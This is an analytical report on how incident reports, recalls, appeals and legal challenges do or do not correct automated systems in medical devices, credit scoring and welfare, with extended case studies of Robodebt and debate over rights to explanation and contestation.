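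Even a real increase in position errors would not necessarily mean the AI was at fault. Acclarent advertised a feature that identified parts of the patient's anatomy and plotted a path between two points. Showing an instrument's position is a navigation system's basic function, which TruDi presumably performed before 2021. The new software may have interfered with this function, or the fault may lie in the tracking equipment or how staff set it up.

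The reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't establish the cause. An investigator would need to know how many operations used each software version, the recorded positions of the instruments, and whether the AI features were switched on. The companies and hospitals may have this information, but a surgeon deciding whether to use TruDi, or a patient deciding whether to agree to it, has only the reports.

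### Why a missed diagnosis rarely looks like a malfunction

TruDi's errors occurred in an operating theatre with people watching, but diagnostic software can fail without anything appearing to go wrong. American rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. Software specified to find 90 percent of cancers can miss one and still meet its specification, so a missed cancer is not necessarily a malfunction. The event may still be reportable if it contributed to a serious injury.

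Babic and colleagues give the example of software that predicts an 80 percent chance of disease for a patient who turns out to be healthy. This may not be an error, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the software gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong with the software, and no single patient's report would reveal it.

The same is true of a gradual loss of accuracy. Imagine a hospital that screens 10,000 women a year, 60 of whom have cancer. The software finds 90 percent of the cancers and misses six. The hospital then buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly from those used to train the software, which now finds only 80 percent. It misses 12 cancers a year, but any of those 12 women could be one of the six it would have missed anyway. Some of them will not fall ill for years. Across 100 such hospitals, the software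 would miss 600 more cancers a year, perhaps without anyone reporting a malfunction.

Researchers distinguish two causes of such losses. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as new scanners or older patients. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the disease, for example when a hospital moves a model to a population where the same symptoms usually have a different cause. A third problem, instability, arises when two patients who are alike in every medically relevant way get different results. For example, a skin cancer model might rely on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so flag harmless moles more often on pale patients. Detecting instability requires comparing at least two patients, but a report normally concerns only one.

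Doctors may also stop using bad software. In another of Babic and colleagues' examples, emergency doctors ignore a tool because it doesn't help them. They are unlikely to complain, so the manufacturer may never learn that the tool is useless.

Patients seldom report problems with software that reads scans, largely because they do not know it read theirs. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) lists other reasons why device incidents go unreported, including failure to recognise the device's role, not knowing how to report, and workplace culture. A patient who does report has little to gain personally and may not even get a reply.

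### What recalls show

Manufacturers sometimes recall software for giving wrong answers. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Of these events, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, so one underlying problem could produce several events.

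About 43 percent of the recall events came within a year of the device's clearance, roughly twice the proportion for all devices that reached the market by the same route. Part of this difference may be because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. Devices whose manufacturers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products early, but large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults. Of the recall events, 108 were still unresolved, and 20 of those were more than three years old.

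*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices from authorisation to recall or August 2024, and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of them.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

These differences shrank considerably when the researchers allowed for other features of the devices. The estimated recall risk was then 1.39 times as high when information was missing, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, a range that includes no difference. The researchers still counted this as an association because they required only an 80 percent probability that the risk was higher. Together the two studies give a regulator some reason to ask for better evidence before a device goes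 on sale, but they do not establish that a clinical study would have prevented the recalls.

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching incident report in MAUDE and no matching European safety notice. The researchers matched records by name and may have missed some. If they did not, about half of these devices were recalled without any earlier public warning, possibly because the manufacturer found the fault in its own tests or acted on complaints that it did not have to report.

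Software sold on its own, which includes many programs that read scans, was recalled less often than software combined with hardware (2 percent compared with 12 percent). This may be because it is safer or because its errors are harder to notice. Manufacturers can also fix some errors in routine updates that they never label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out such updates.

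There is little other evidence to check the recall figures against. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials and publications on all the AI devices on the FDA's list in December 2025 and found that only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

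### Measuring accuracy without waiting for complaints

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report substantial changes in a model's training data, or in where hospitals use it, to the FDA every three months, and to check whether similar patients get similar results. They also favour labels, like those on food, that state which patient groups the manufacturer tested the software on. These measures would help a hospital judge whether a product suits its patients. But Babic and colleagues accept that the patient population can change without the manufacturer's knowledge, so the manufacturer may have nothing to report. Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, which is to make clearance expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

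The FDA has also been moving towards measurement, although slowly. In autumn 2025 it asked for ideas on how to detect changes in AI devices' performance over time, as Law (2025) reported in *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*. The FDA's (2026) discussion paper on generative AI devices, published in August, also asked about monitoring after sale. On 3 December ECRI (2026), a patient-safety non-profit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help build the method. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable.

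ECRI also runs its own reporting network, which it has extended to AI. It investigates the incidents clinicians send in and shares its findings with whoever reported them. This gives doctors a better reason to report than an official system where they may never hear back, but the network still depends on somebody noticing the error.

Staff at the imaginary hospital could catch the problem by comparing each year's 60 cancers with what the software had originally found. If the software still detected 90 percent of cancers, it would miss 12 or more in fewer than 2 percent of years, so 12 misses would be a clear warning. A small clinic with ten cancers a year could not tell whether a rise from one miss to two was just bad luck, and would have to pool its results with those of similar clinics. Even the larger hospital would have to wait for later diagnoses, keep the original outputs and pay someone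 to do the comparison.

Schabacker advises hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to override it, stop its use across a department and declare it safe again. Otherwise a hospital could discover that its software was missing twice as many cancers and keep using it while waiting for the manufacturer to reply.

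## Whether credit, benefits and data protection cases reach developers

Lenders and welfare agencies seldom have to keep a file of complaints and investigate their causes, as device manufacturers must. A person can therefore win her loan or benefit on appeal while the fault that led to the refusal keeps affecting others. Feedback means that a successful challenge changes the model, its data or its use for those other people.

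Suppose a lender's model uses how long applicants have held their jobs. Self-employed people often leave that field blank, and the software treats a blank as zero months. In one year the lender wrongly refuses 400 people for this reason. Twenty of them appeal, each to a different member of staff, and all 20 win. The reversal rate on appeal is therefore 100 percent, but the other 380 people still have no loan.

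Reversing a decision leads to a fix in the software only if three things happen. The lender has to record the cause of the mistake, not just the new result. Somebody has to tell the developer, who may have sold the same software to 50 other lenders. The developer then has to change the software, in this case so that it rejects a blank field. If each step happened half the time, a single reversal would have a one in eight chance of leading to a fix, and 20 independent reversals would have a 93 percent chance of leading to at least one. But the failures would not be independent. If the lender's form for closing an appeal has no space for the cause, the lender loses that information in all 20 cases.

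Fixing the software would help only future applicants. To reach the 380, the lender has to search its old refusals for the same cause whenever a refusal is reversed. Suppose it finds 1,000 refusals with a blank field. Staff might need weeks to ask those applicants for the missing figure, but rerunning the model would take minutes. Without the search, the 380 stay refused, and most will never learn that 20 people in the same position won.

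### Disputes over American credit reports

When an American disputes an entry in her credit report and the firm that supplied it finds a mistake, that firm must report the correction to every nationwide bureau it supplied. A bureau must have procedures to stop a deleted entry from reappearing. If she asks, the bureau must also tell anyone who received her report in the past six months, or any employer who received it in the past two years. But nobody has to send the correction to the firm that built the score.

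A consumer who corrects an error in her credit file may not need her dispute to reach the developer of the scoring formula. Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO scores, designs the formula, and the credit bureaus run it on their own files. The next time a lender asks for her score, the bureau calculates it from the corrected file. Whether disputes reach Fair Isaac matters when the formula itself is at fault, because the right to dispute covers the entries in a file, not the weight a formula gives them.

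Developers of credit scores learn about faults in them mainly by comparing scores with later repayment in large samples of anonymous credit files. In May 2014 the CFPB published *Data Point: Medical Debt and Credit Scores*, which used about five million records and found that scores underestimated the creditworthiness of people with medical debts in collection, typically by about 10 points. That August, Fair Isaac announced a version that gave unpaid medical debts less weight. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the study had some influence. Many mortgage lenders kept using older versions for years, so a developer's correction may not change the decisions people get. A lender's own model is harder to check this way because the lender has no repayments to compare for the applicants it refused.

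A company can keep using a faulty rule after losing in court. In 2005 TransUnion, one of the three main credit bureaus, told a car dealer that Sandra Cortez might be on the government's list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A woman on the list had a similar name but was 27 years younger. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the company in *Cortez v. Trans Union* (2010). The following year TransUnion was still using outside software that compared only names, and it wrongly flagged Sergio Ramirez, whose case reached the Supreme Court. Justice Clarence Thomas observed in his dissent that the company had not started comparing birth dates after the Cortez verdict. It had mostly changed its wording from "match" to "potential match".

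### Corrections under the GDPR

Article 19 is the closest thing the GDPR has to a feedback duty. A company that corrects or erases someone's data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a credit agency deletes another woman's court judgment from Lena's file, it has to tell the banks that received the entry. If Lena first persuades a bank to correct its own records, the bank need not tell the agency, because the agency was the source of the entry. Companies that use the data are therefore told about corrections, but whoever made the error or built the model usually is not.

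Article 19 also covers only the data. When a reviewer overturns a refusal under Article 22 because the model was wrong, the regulation does not expressly require the bank to record the cause, tell the developer or look for other people with the same problem. The preamble calls for measures to correct factors that cause inaccuracies, and the EU regulators' guidelines recommend regular testing whose results feed back into the design, but neither is binding by itself. A data protection authority can order a company to change how it uses data, as Finland's did with Svea Ekonomi, but such orders usually bind the deployer.

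### The AI Act's duties to inform developers

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring all three links. Article 26(5) requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the developer's instructions and, "where relevant", to inform the developer. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the developer or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer.

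Article 72 of the Act requires developers to run a monitoring system that actively collects and analyses data on performance throughout the product's life, including data from deployers. Another article requires them to correct a system that they have reason to think breaks the Act. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone died and two days in the most widespread cases. They must also investigate the incidents.

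These rules do not clearly cover a wrongly refused loan. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If the blank field caused mostly women to be refused, it might count as discrimination. If it affected all self-employed people alike, it probably would not be a serious incident, and the lender would have to decide whether 20 reversals were "relevant". A developer could remove that doubt by using its instructions to ask lenders to report reversals and their causes. Banks also have a partial exception, since they satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law. The Act does not make clear how much they must then pass on.

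None of this yet applies to credit scoring. Article 26(5) is among the postponed rules, and National Law Review confirms that these start on 2 December 2027 for credit assessment. Articles 72 and 73 are in the same chapter as Article 86, and their start date is just as unclear. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* warned in May that the delay did not cover every provision relevant to high-risk systems. Still, a developer of credit software is unlikely to have to comply with Article 72 or 73 before the classification rules start. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

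| Rules | Recording the cause | Telling the developer | Acting for other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit reports | Not required | Not required; the data supplier and other bureaus hear of corrections | Only by correcting the same person's entry elsewhere |
| GDPR | Not expressly required | Not required; recipients of corrected data must hear | Only if a regulator or court orders it |
| AI Act, once in force | Through monitoring | Where relevant, and for risks and serious incidents | The developer must correct a system that breaks the Act |

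### Robodebt

In each of these systems, the deployer and the developer may have no contact with each other. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test because the government department that made the decisions also designed the method, so its officials did not need to inform anyone outside the department.

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for benefit overpayments. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The software spread that total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. A student might earn 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of the tax year, then stop work and claim a benefit for the second half. Averaging would assign 1,000 dollars to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the software would show 13 fortnights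 of undeclared earnings even though she had correctly reported no income while on the benefit.

Her situation would have been common. Carney (2026) reports in *Australian Social Services Scandals* that, by the department's own data, fewer than one in ten recipients had stable fortnightly incomes. An expert who reported to the later public inquiry notes on Austaxpolicy that the method suits students especially badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

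The department then asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years after she had lost her payslips. It could legally get pay records from employers but left that work to her. If she did not explain, it treated the averaged figure as proof of a debt and could take money from her benefits, tax refund or bank account. Carney writes that the number of debts rose from 20,000 a year, when staff handled them, to 20,000 a week at the peak. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Beach put the amount unlawfully claimed at no less than 1.763 billion dollars, from about 433,000 people. The government collected about 751 million dollars of it. Carney puts the number of people higher, at 526,000.

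In late 2014, before averaging began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that it might not fit the legislation. The minister, Scott Morrison, learned in February 2015 that a change in the law would be needed. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way of assessing income would stay the same. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

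### The tribunal rulings

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and many who did won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and then a part-time member of the tribunal, held that averaged income could not prove a debt. He told the benefits department to recalculate using actual fortnightly pay. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the royal commission's findings, one of the benefits department's lawyers saw no legal error in the ruling and no grounds for appeal. The benefits department accepted the ruling for that one person but kept averaging other people's income.

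Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned that the government would not renew his term, although the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found too little evidence to conclude that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that she counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied with debts based on averaging and 114 in which it accepted them. The department considered itself free to reject the 431 because tribunal members disagreed. Holmes found that the 114 had not considered the relevant law. Although one such ruling did not bind the tribunal in later cases, the department could have appealed any of the 431 it thought were wrong.

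The tribunal's first-tier rulings were private, so claimants could not cite rulings from other people's cases, and the department did not tell tribunal members about them. An appeal would have moved a case to the second tier, where hearings and decisions were public. In 2018 the Department of Social Services dropped an appeal after a warning in an internal note that it would expose the legal problem. That August, outside lawyers advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

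The rulings did not always reach officials even inside the department. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its internal reviews, admitted that she had never read a key one, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The royal commission found no system for learning from tribunal decisions or bringing important ones to senior officials. Poor communication only partly explains the failure, because several lawyers knew about the problem. The government expected the wider package of welfare measures to save 1.7 billion dollars over five years, mostly through this scheme. It could cancel one debt at a cost of a few thousand dollars, but accepting the reason for the cancellation would have ended the scheme.

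The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also failed to stop it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

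Litigation ended the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left no dispute before a judge could rule on the method. The government conceded the next test case, Deanna Amato's, that November and stopped relying on averaging alone.

### The settlements and reforms

In 2020 the government promised to refund the money it had collected. A class action settlement added about 112 million dollars in 2021. Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He thought a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy (The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021)). The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class used them to seek an appeal,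 arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the first settlement's orders and approved a new settlement worth up to 548.5 million dollars on top of the earlier payment. Of this, 475 million is for compensation, including 35 million that goes to the firm that funded the appeal. People can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payment is 1,000 or 1,750 dollars, depending on whether the government took money it was not owed. People who suffered a psychiatric illness after a relative's death can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped. About 116,000 people have registered. The first settlement did not require registration, and one objector argued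 that the most vulnerable people were unlikely to realise that they now had to register.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several about feedback. It recommended that officials identify tribunal cases that raise important legal issues and bring them to senior staff, and that the tribunal publish such cases. It also called for a body to audit automated decisions and for agencies to let independent experts examine their algorithms.

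Parliament has replaced the tribunal. Carney reports that the new one can no longer keep adverse first-tier rulings from public view, and that its leaders must refer systemic problems to department heads, ministers or an advisory council and publish the responses. But a tribunal learns of a problem only if people apply, and he calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebts reached the old one. The commission's 545 cases would make it nearer one in 1,500 if each case concerned a single debt. At the time of his lecture, Australia still had no general law on automated decisions and no audit body.

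Software may also stay the same after the law changes. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that another Australian welfare system was still applying penalties automatically after Parliament had made them discretionary, because nobody had reprogrammed it.

### Reversals as training data

Retraining the model on the decisions that reviewers have overturned would do almost nothing in the invented example. If the developer trains the model on 100,000 past applications, the 20 corrected ones are 0.02 percent of the total. If the developer also treats the lender's past decisions as the right answers, the data will contain 380 refusals and 20 approvals for people with the same fault in their files, so the model will learn to keep refusing them.

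The 20 people who appealed are also unlikely to be typical of the 400 who were wrongly refused. Suppose that half of the 400 went to university, and that graduates filed 18 of the appeals. A model trained on the reversals could learn to ignore blank fields for graduates but still count them against everyone else. A statistician would try to correct this by giving each graduate's case a weight of 200/18, or about 11, and each of the other two a weight of 100. But then two people would represent 200, and anything unusual about them would be magnified a hundredfold. The lender would also need to know how many people it had wrongly refused in each group. It could find out only by searching the old files, which would make estimates from the appeals unnecessary.

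Some reversals would make the model less accurate if they were added to its training data. A manager may approve a loan to keep a long-standing customer, and a tribunal may cancel a debt because the notice was defective. Lena's new job contract could justify lending to her, but the model has no field for it. If the developer adds her case without that fact, the model will underestimate the risk of lending to people on her old salary.

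Clear-cut reversals are more useful as test cases than for retraining, because one well-described case is enough for a test, while retraining would need hundreds. For example, the developer could keep one application with a blank field and check that every new version handles it properly.

### Challenges that changed a system

Researchers have documented few cases in which an ordinary complaint about credit or benefits led a developer to correct a model. The best collection, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), covers 43 disputes of many kinds, from lawsuits to staff protests. The paper draws on news reports, official statements and court documents, and finds that organisations often gave individuals a remedy while resisting wider change. Arkansas, for example, granted back pay over its home care cuts but resisted an audit of the algorithm.

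The quickest successes came when institutions withdrew an algorithm rather than repairing it. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that set A-level grades, which decide university places, after students protested. Stanford University abandoned one that had selected few of its junior doctors for early Covid vaccines. Pi and colleagues note that in both cases the harm was immediate, people could see who was responsible, and a cheap alternative was available. Teachers' assessments could replace the A-level algorithm within days. A bank that decides thousands of applications a day has no such substitute, and a refused borrower has no ready group of fellow applicants to protest with.

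Court orders have produced slower changes. In 2017, five years after the dispute began, Idaho agreed to replace the formula behind its cuts to disability care budgets, but it had still not fully replaced it by 2026. Michigan's unemployment agency searched its old cases only after lawsuits, an audit and pressure from a congressman.

One Australian case came closer to the search that the 380 would need. A claimant challenged how the welfare agency had assigned earnings to payment periods, and the courts confirmed that the method had been unlawful until the law changed in 2020. According to Carney, the government legislated for a $286 million compensation scheme that did not require each person to appeal. It did not recalculate everyone's payments.

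These cases probably understate how often feedback succeeds, because Pi and colleagues relied on public sources. A lender that traced a blank field, fixed it and wrote to 380 people would have little reason to announce it. Neither the applicants nor a regulator can tell that lender from one that only approved the 20 applicants and closed their files.

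## Whether individual complaints can correct automated systems

People who favour a right to challenge automated decisions usually expect it to help more than the person who complains. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, an article on AI in American government, makes the point that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. The case for such a right rests on three claims:

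- The affected person knows facts that the system lacks.
- A right to challenge respects her as someone who runs her own life.
- Challenges reveal errors.

If these claims are true, a right to challenge should make decisions both fairer and more accurate. But the argument is much stronger for the decisions people challenge than for the others a system makes. It extends to the others only if a deployer who finds an error in one case also corrects it in the rest, and there are few documented examples of that.

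### What the affected person knows

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022), the best-known philosophical defence of that right, bases it on "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to put her interests and values to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. This includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes. People need this ability partly because they are often the best judges of their own interests.

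People may know the facts of a decision without knowing which of them matter. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, then complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. Vredenburgh thinks that most people in Behm's position, without a lawyer for a father, would not have complained. Similarly, an applicant may learn that an employer rejected her because of her credit score, but not that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this is doubtful.

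Critics conclude that algorithmic explanations are too hard for laypeople to interpret. Huang and Grote summarise a 2025 paper by Grote and Paulo, who argue that interpreting one correctly takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field. Vredenburgh accepts that a simple explanation may leave out what matters, that a detailed one may help only people who can afford experts, and that tailoring one to each person could cost deployers too much. She proposes that deployers state their general rules and the reasons for them, and that free experts help people use this information.

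Knowing a system's general rules is enough to see why a decision was wrong when the rule itself is at fault. A seasonal worker who knew that Robodebt spread her income evenly over the year could have seen why her debt was wrong. General rules are much less useful when the software does not follow them. In Arkansas, an accurate description of the home care formula would not have revealed the coding error that affected people with cerebral palsy. Experts provided free to complainants could have found the error only with access to the software, and someone would have had to pay them.

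The critics' objection is also limited to explanations of models, so it doesn't apply to a person disputing a wrong income figure, which requires no understanding of the model.

### Respect for the person

A right to challenge decisions could be worth having even if it did not make them more accurate. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes the value of challenges in correcting errors from their value in respecting people's dignity. Vredenburgh illustrates the second with Josef K., the hero of Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him or the rules of the court, so he can neither obey the rules nor show that he is innocent. She argues that people can reasonably reject institutions like this if they cannot avoid dealing with them. But the burden imposed by a right to explanation also has to be tolerable.

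Taylor (2024), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that individual complaints based on a right to explanation can correct automated systems. With a complex model, nobody may be able to identify which factors made the difference to a decision. She also argues that asking a model for its reasons treats it as a rational being, and compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. A right to explanation would also, in her view, subject institutions to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She would judge automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it works.

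The comparison with a cloud is a good argument against questioning the model, but not against questioning the bank that uses it. In one of Taylor's examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant lacks a long loan history. Such a history may indicate responsible borrowing, or it may just go with being well off. The bank decided to rely on it and can be asked why. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons, but points out that owners usually hide them. That seems a better argument for requiring disclosure than for giving up on explanations. The argument for disclosure is weaker if the bank let a model choose among thousands of variables, because the bank's only reason may be that the chosen variables predict repayment.

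Judging a system by its overall outcomes leaves the individual with little to do. An applicant who learns that 95 percent of a lender's refusals are correct still has no way to show that hers was wrong. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's autonomy. Huang and Grote make the same objection to Grote and Paulo, who want independent institutions to establish that models are safe, much as they do in medicine.

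In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg reject a general right to an explanation. According to a summary by their research group, MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they find such a right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, but accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes. This seems to leave room for narrower rights, such as one for people accused of fraud.

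Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to the system-wide risk assessments and audits that dominate American proposals. One existing scheme they study is the Fair Credit Billing Act, which gives an American who finds an error on her credit card statement 60 days to write to the card issuer. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and 90 days at most, and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The scheme shows that private companies can handle very large numbers of individual disputes, which partly answers the objection about cost. But billing errors are an easy case because the customer can see the charge and keeps her money during the dispute, whereas a refused borrower may see only the refusal and has to wait without the loan.

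Complaining is also harder for some people than for others, and a right that takes months to use does little for people who can't spare the time. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides redress into starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence and responding to the outcome, and describes obstacles at every step. It quotes the scholar Sara Ahmed on formal complaints: "You end up having to complain about how your complaint is handled." It also cites EU surveys in which some consumers were reluctant to sue however much money they had lost, especially those who were older, less educated, widowed or living alone, or who did not use computers.

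### Whether challenges reveal errors

A single complaint can expose a fault that affects hundreds of people. In 2020 an American applied to teach for iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, and was rejected at once. The next day she sent the same application with a later date of birth and was offered an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000, to be shared among more than 200 rejected applicants. The settlement depended on both her experiment and the agency's willingness to sue. Pi and Proctor use the case to show how slowly people recognise such harms, since each rejection looked isolated.

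This potential to help others is central to the legal scholar Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008). Citron argued, as Abiri explains, that automation upsets traditional safeguards and that people need new ones suited to decisions made by code. She also thought courts should count the benefit to others when deciding whether a thorough hearing is worth its cost. For example, a hearing with a software expert might cost $20,000 when the claimant stands to gain only $2,000. If the same fault has cost 300 people $2,000 each, the hearing could be worth $600,000, but only if the agency corrects the fault for all of them.

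Critics object that people who complain are not typical of those harmed. That matters less for discovering a fault than for measuring it. If *n* people suffer from the same fault and each independently complains with probability *p*, the chance of at least one complaint is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an automated system affects 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of complaining, at least one almost certainly will. If people cannot know about the system, that chance is zero, however many people it affects. Pittsburgh used a predictive policing algorithm from February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a research paper.

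Unequal rates of complaint do more damage when an agency's system has several faults. A benefits agency might have two, each causing 300 people to be wrongly refused. The first affects graduates, and 10 percent of them complain. The second affects people with little schooling, and 0.1 percent of them complain. The agency can expect about 30 complaints about the first fault, but has only a 26 percent chance of receiving any about the second. If it fixes only the first, wrong refusals fall from 600 to 300, and everyone still wrongly refused has little schooling. The system has become more accurate but less fair between the two groups, whereas the argument for individual redress assumes that complaints improve both accuracy and fairness.

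### How institutions respond

Even a well-founded complaint may meet determined resistance. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes in which the challengers were affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional groups, and regulators. They sorted the responses of companies and public authorities into six kinds.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that a chatbot that had misled a customer was "a separate legal entity" |
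| Denying or playing down harm | The driverless car company Cruise at first did not tell California regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company based in New York, argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to it |
| Defending the algorithm | Arkansas officials called the home care formula "much more objective" than human assessors |
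| Withholding information | Idaho claimed that its care budget formula was a trade secret |
| Conceding little or late | Amazon continued a disputed practice while appealing against a fine |

Air Canada blamed its software, but other organisations blame their staff. After a woman who was eight months pregnant was accused because of a false facial recognition match, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work. Pi and colleagues accept that such explanations are sometimes right. Blaming staff can still divert attention from the software, and a complainant may have to answer both defences.

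According to the researchers, success depended on how clearly people could trace the harm to someone, how much support they had, how much it would cost the institution to change, whether anyone could enforce a ruling, and how they framed the dispute. Strength in one respect did not make up for weakness in another. Several European regulators fined Clearview, but it largely avoided paying because it had no base in the EU. By contrast, authors who sued the AI company Anthropic over pirated books had a court that could enforce their claim, and they won a settlement.

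When Idaho claimed trade secrecy, the claimants argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts. This argument won them the agreement to replace the formula without their first having to prove it wrong. The Houston teachers succeeded in a similar way. Vredenburgh and Citron could fairly cite both cases as evidence that individual procedural rights help people challenge a system they cannot inspect.

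But few individuals could have managed it alone. Pi and colleagues advise challengers to document harms systematically, identify every company involved, and keep up the pressure after winning, since institutions often delay promised changes. These are mostly tasks for an organisation with staff and money. Change can also come without any remedy for the people harmed. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted minors' access after media and regulatory pressure, before any of the individual lawsuits against it was resolved.

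The researchers drew their cases from an incident database, two earlier studies and the news, and stopped when new cases added nothing to their categories. This is a reasonable way to find out which tactics exist, but not how common each one is or how often it works. The conditions for success are also the researchers' interpretation of cases whose outcomes they already knew.

### Alternatives to individual complaints

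Other ways of finding and correcting errors shift some of the work away from the affected person, but they have gaps of their own.

| Method | Who detects the harm | Who pays | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual complaint | The affected person | The affected person, in time and effort, and whoever funds the review | People who do not notice the harm or cannot pursue it |
| Representative action | An organisation, often through complaints | The organisation or a funder at first, often the loser in the end | Harms too small or scattered to justify a lawsuit |
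| Ombudsman | Usually the affected person | Taxpayers or a levy on firms | Most harms that nobody reports |
| Regulator's audit | The auditor | Taxpayers or the audited firm | Rare faults and unusual personal circumstances |
| Automatic review of similar cases | The first person to win a challenge | The deployer | Faults that nobody has successfully challenged |
| Testing before use | The developer, deployer or an independent tester | Usually the developer or deployer | Faults that appear after release |

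Representative actions let an organisation sue for many people at once. A 2020 EU directive allows approved organisations to seek compensation for consumers or an order to stop an illegal practice, and the AI Act is among the laws they can enforce. They can seek such an order without any consumer signing up, which helps when people do not know they were harmed. But the directive protects consumers, so workers and benefit claimants generally cannot rely on it. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *Law of Private Remedies in the Governance of AI*, argue that rules built around individual claimants and monetary remedies will fall short for new technologies. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes giving affected groups a collective right to contest a system. This would suit harms that show up only in group statistics, though someone would have to decide who represents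 the group.

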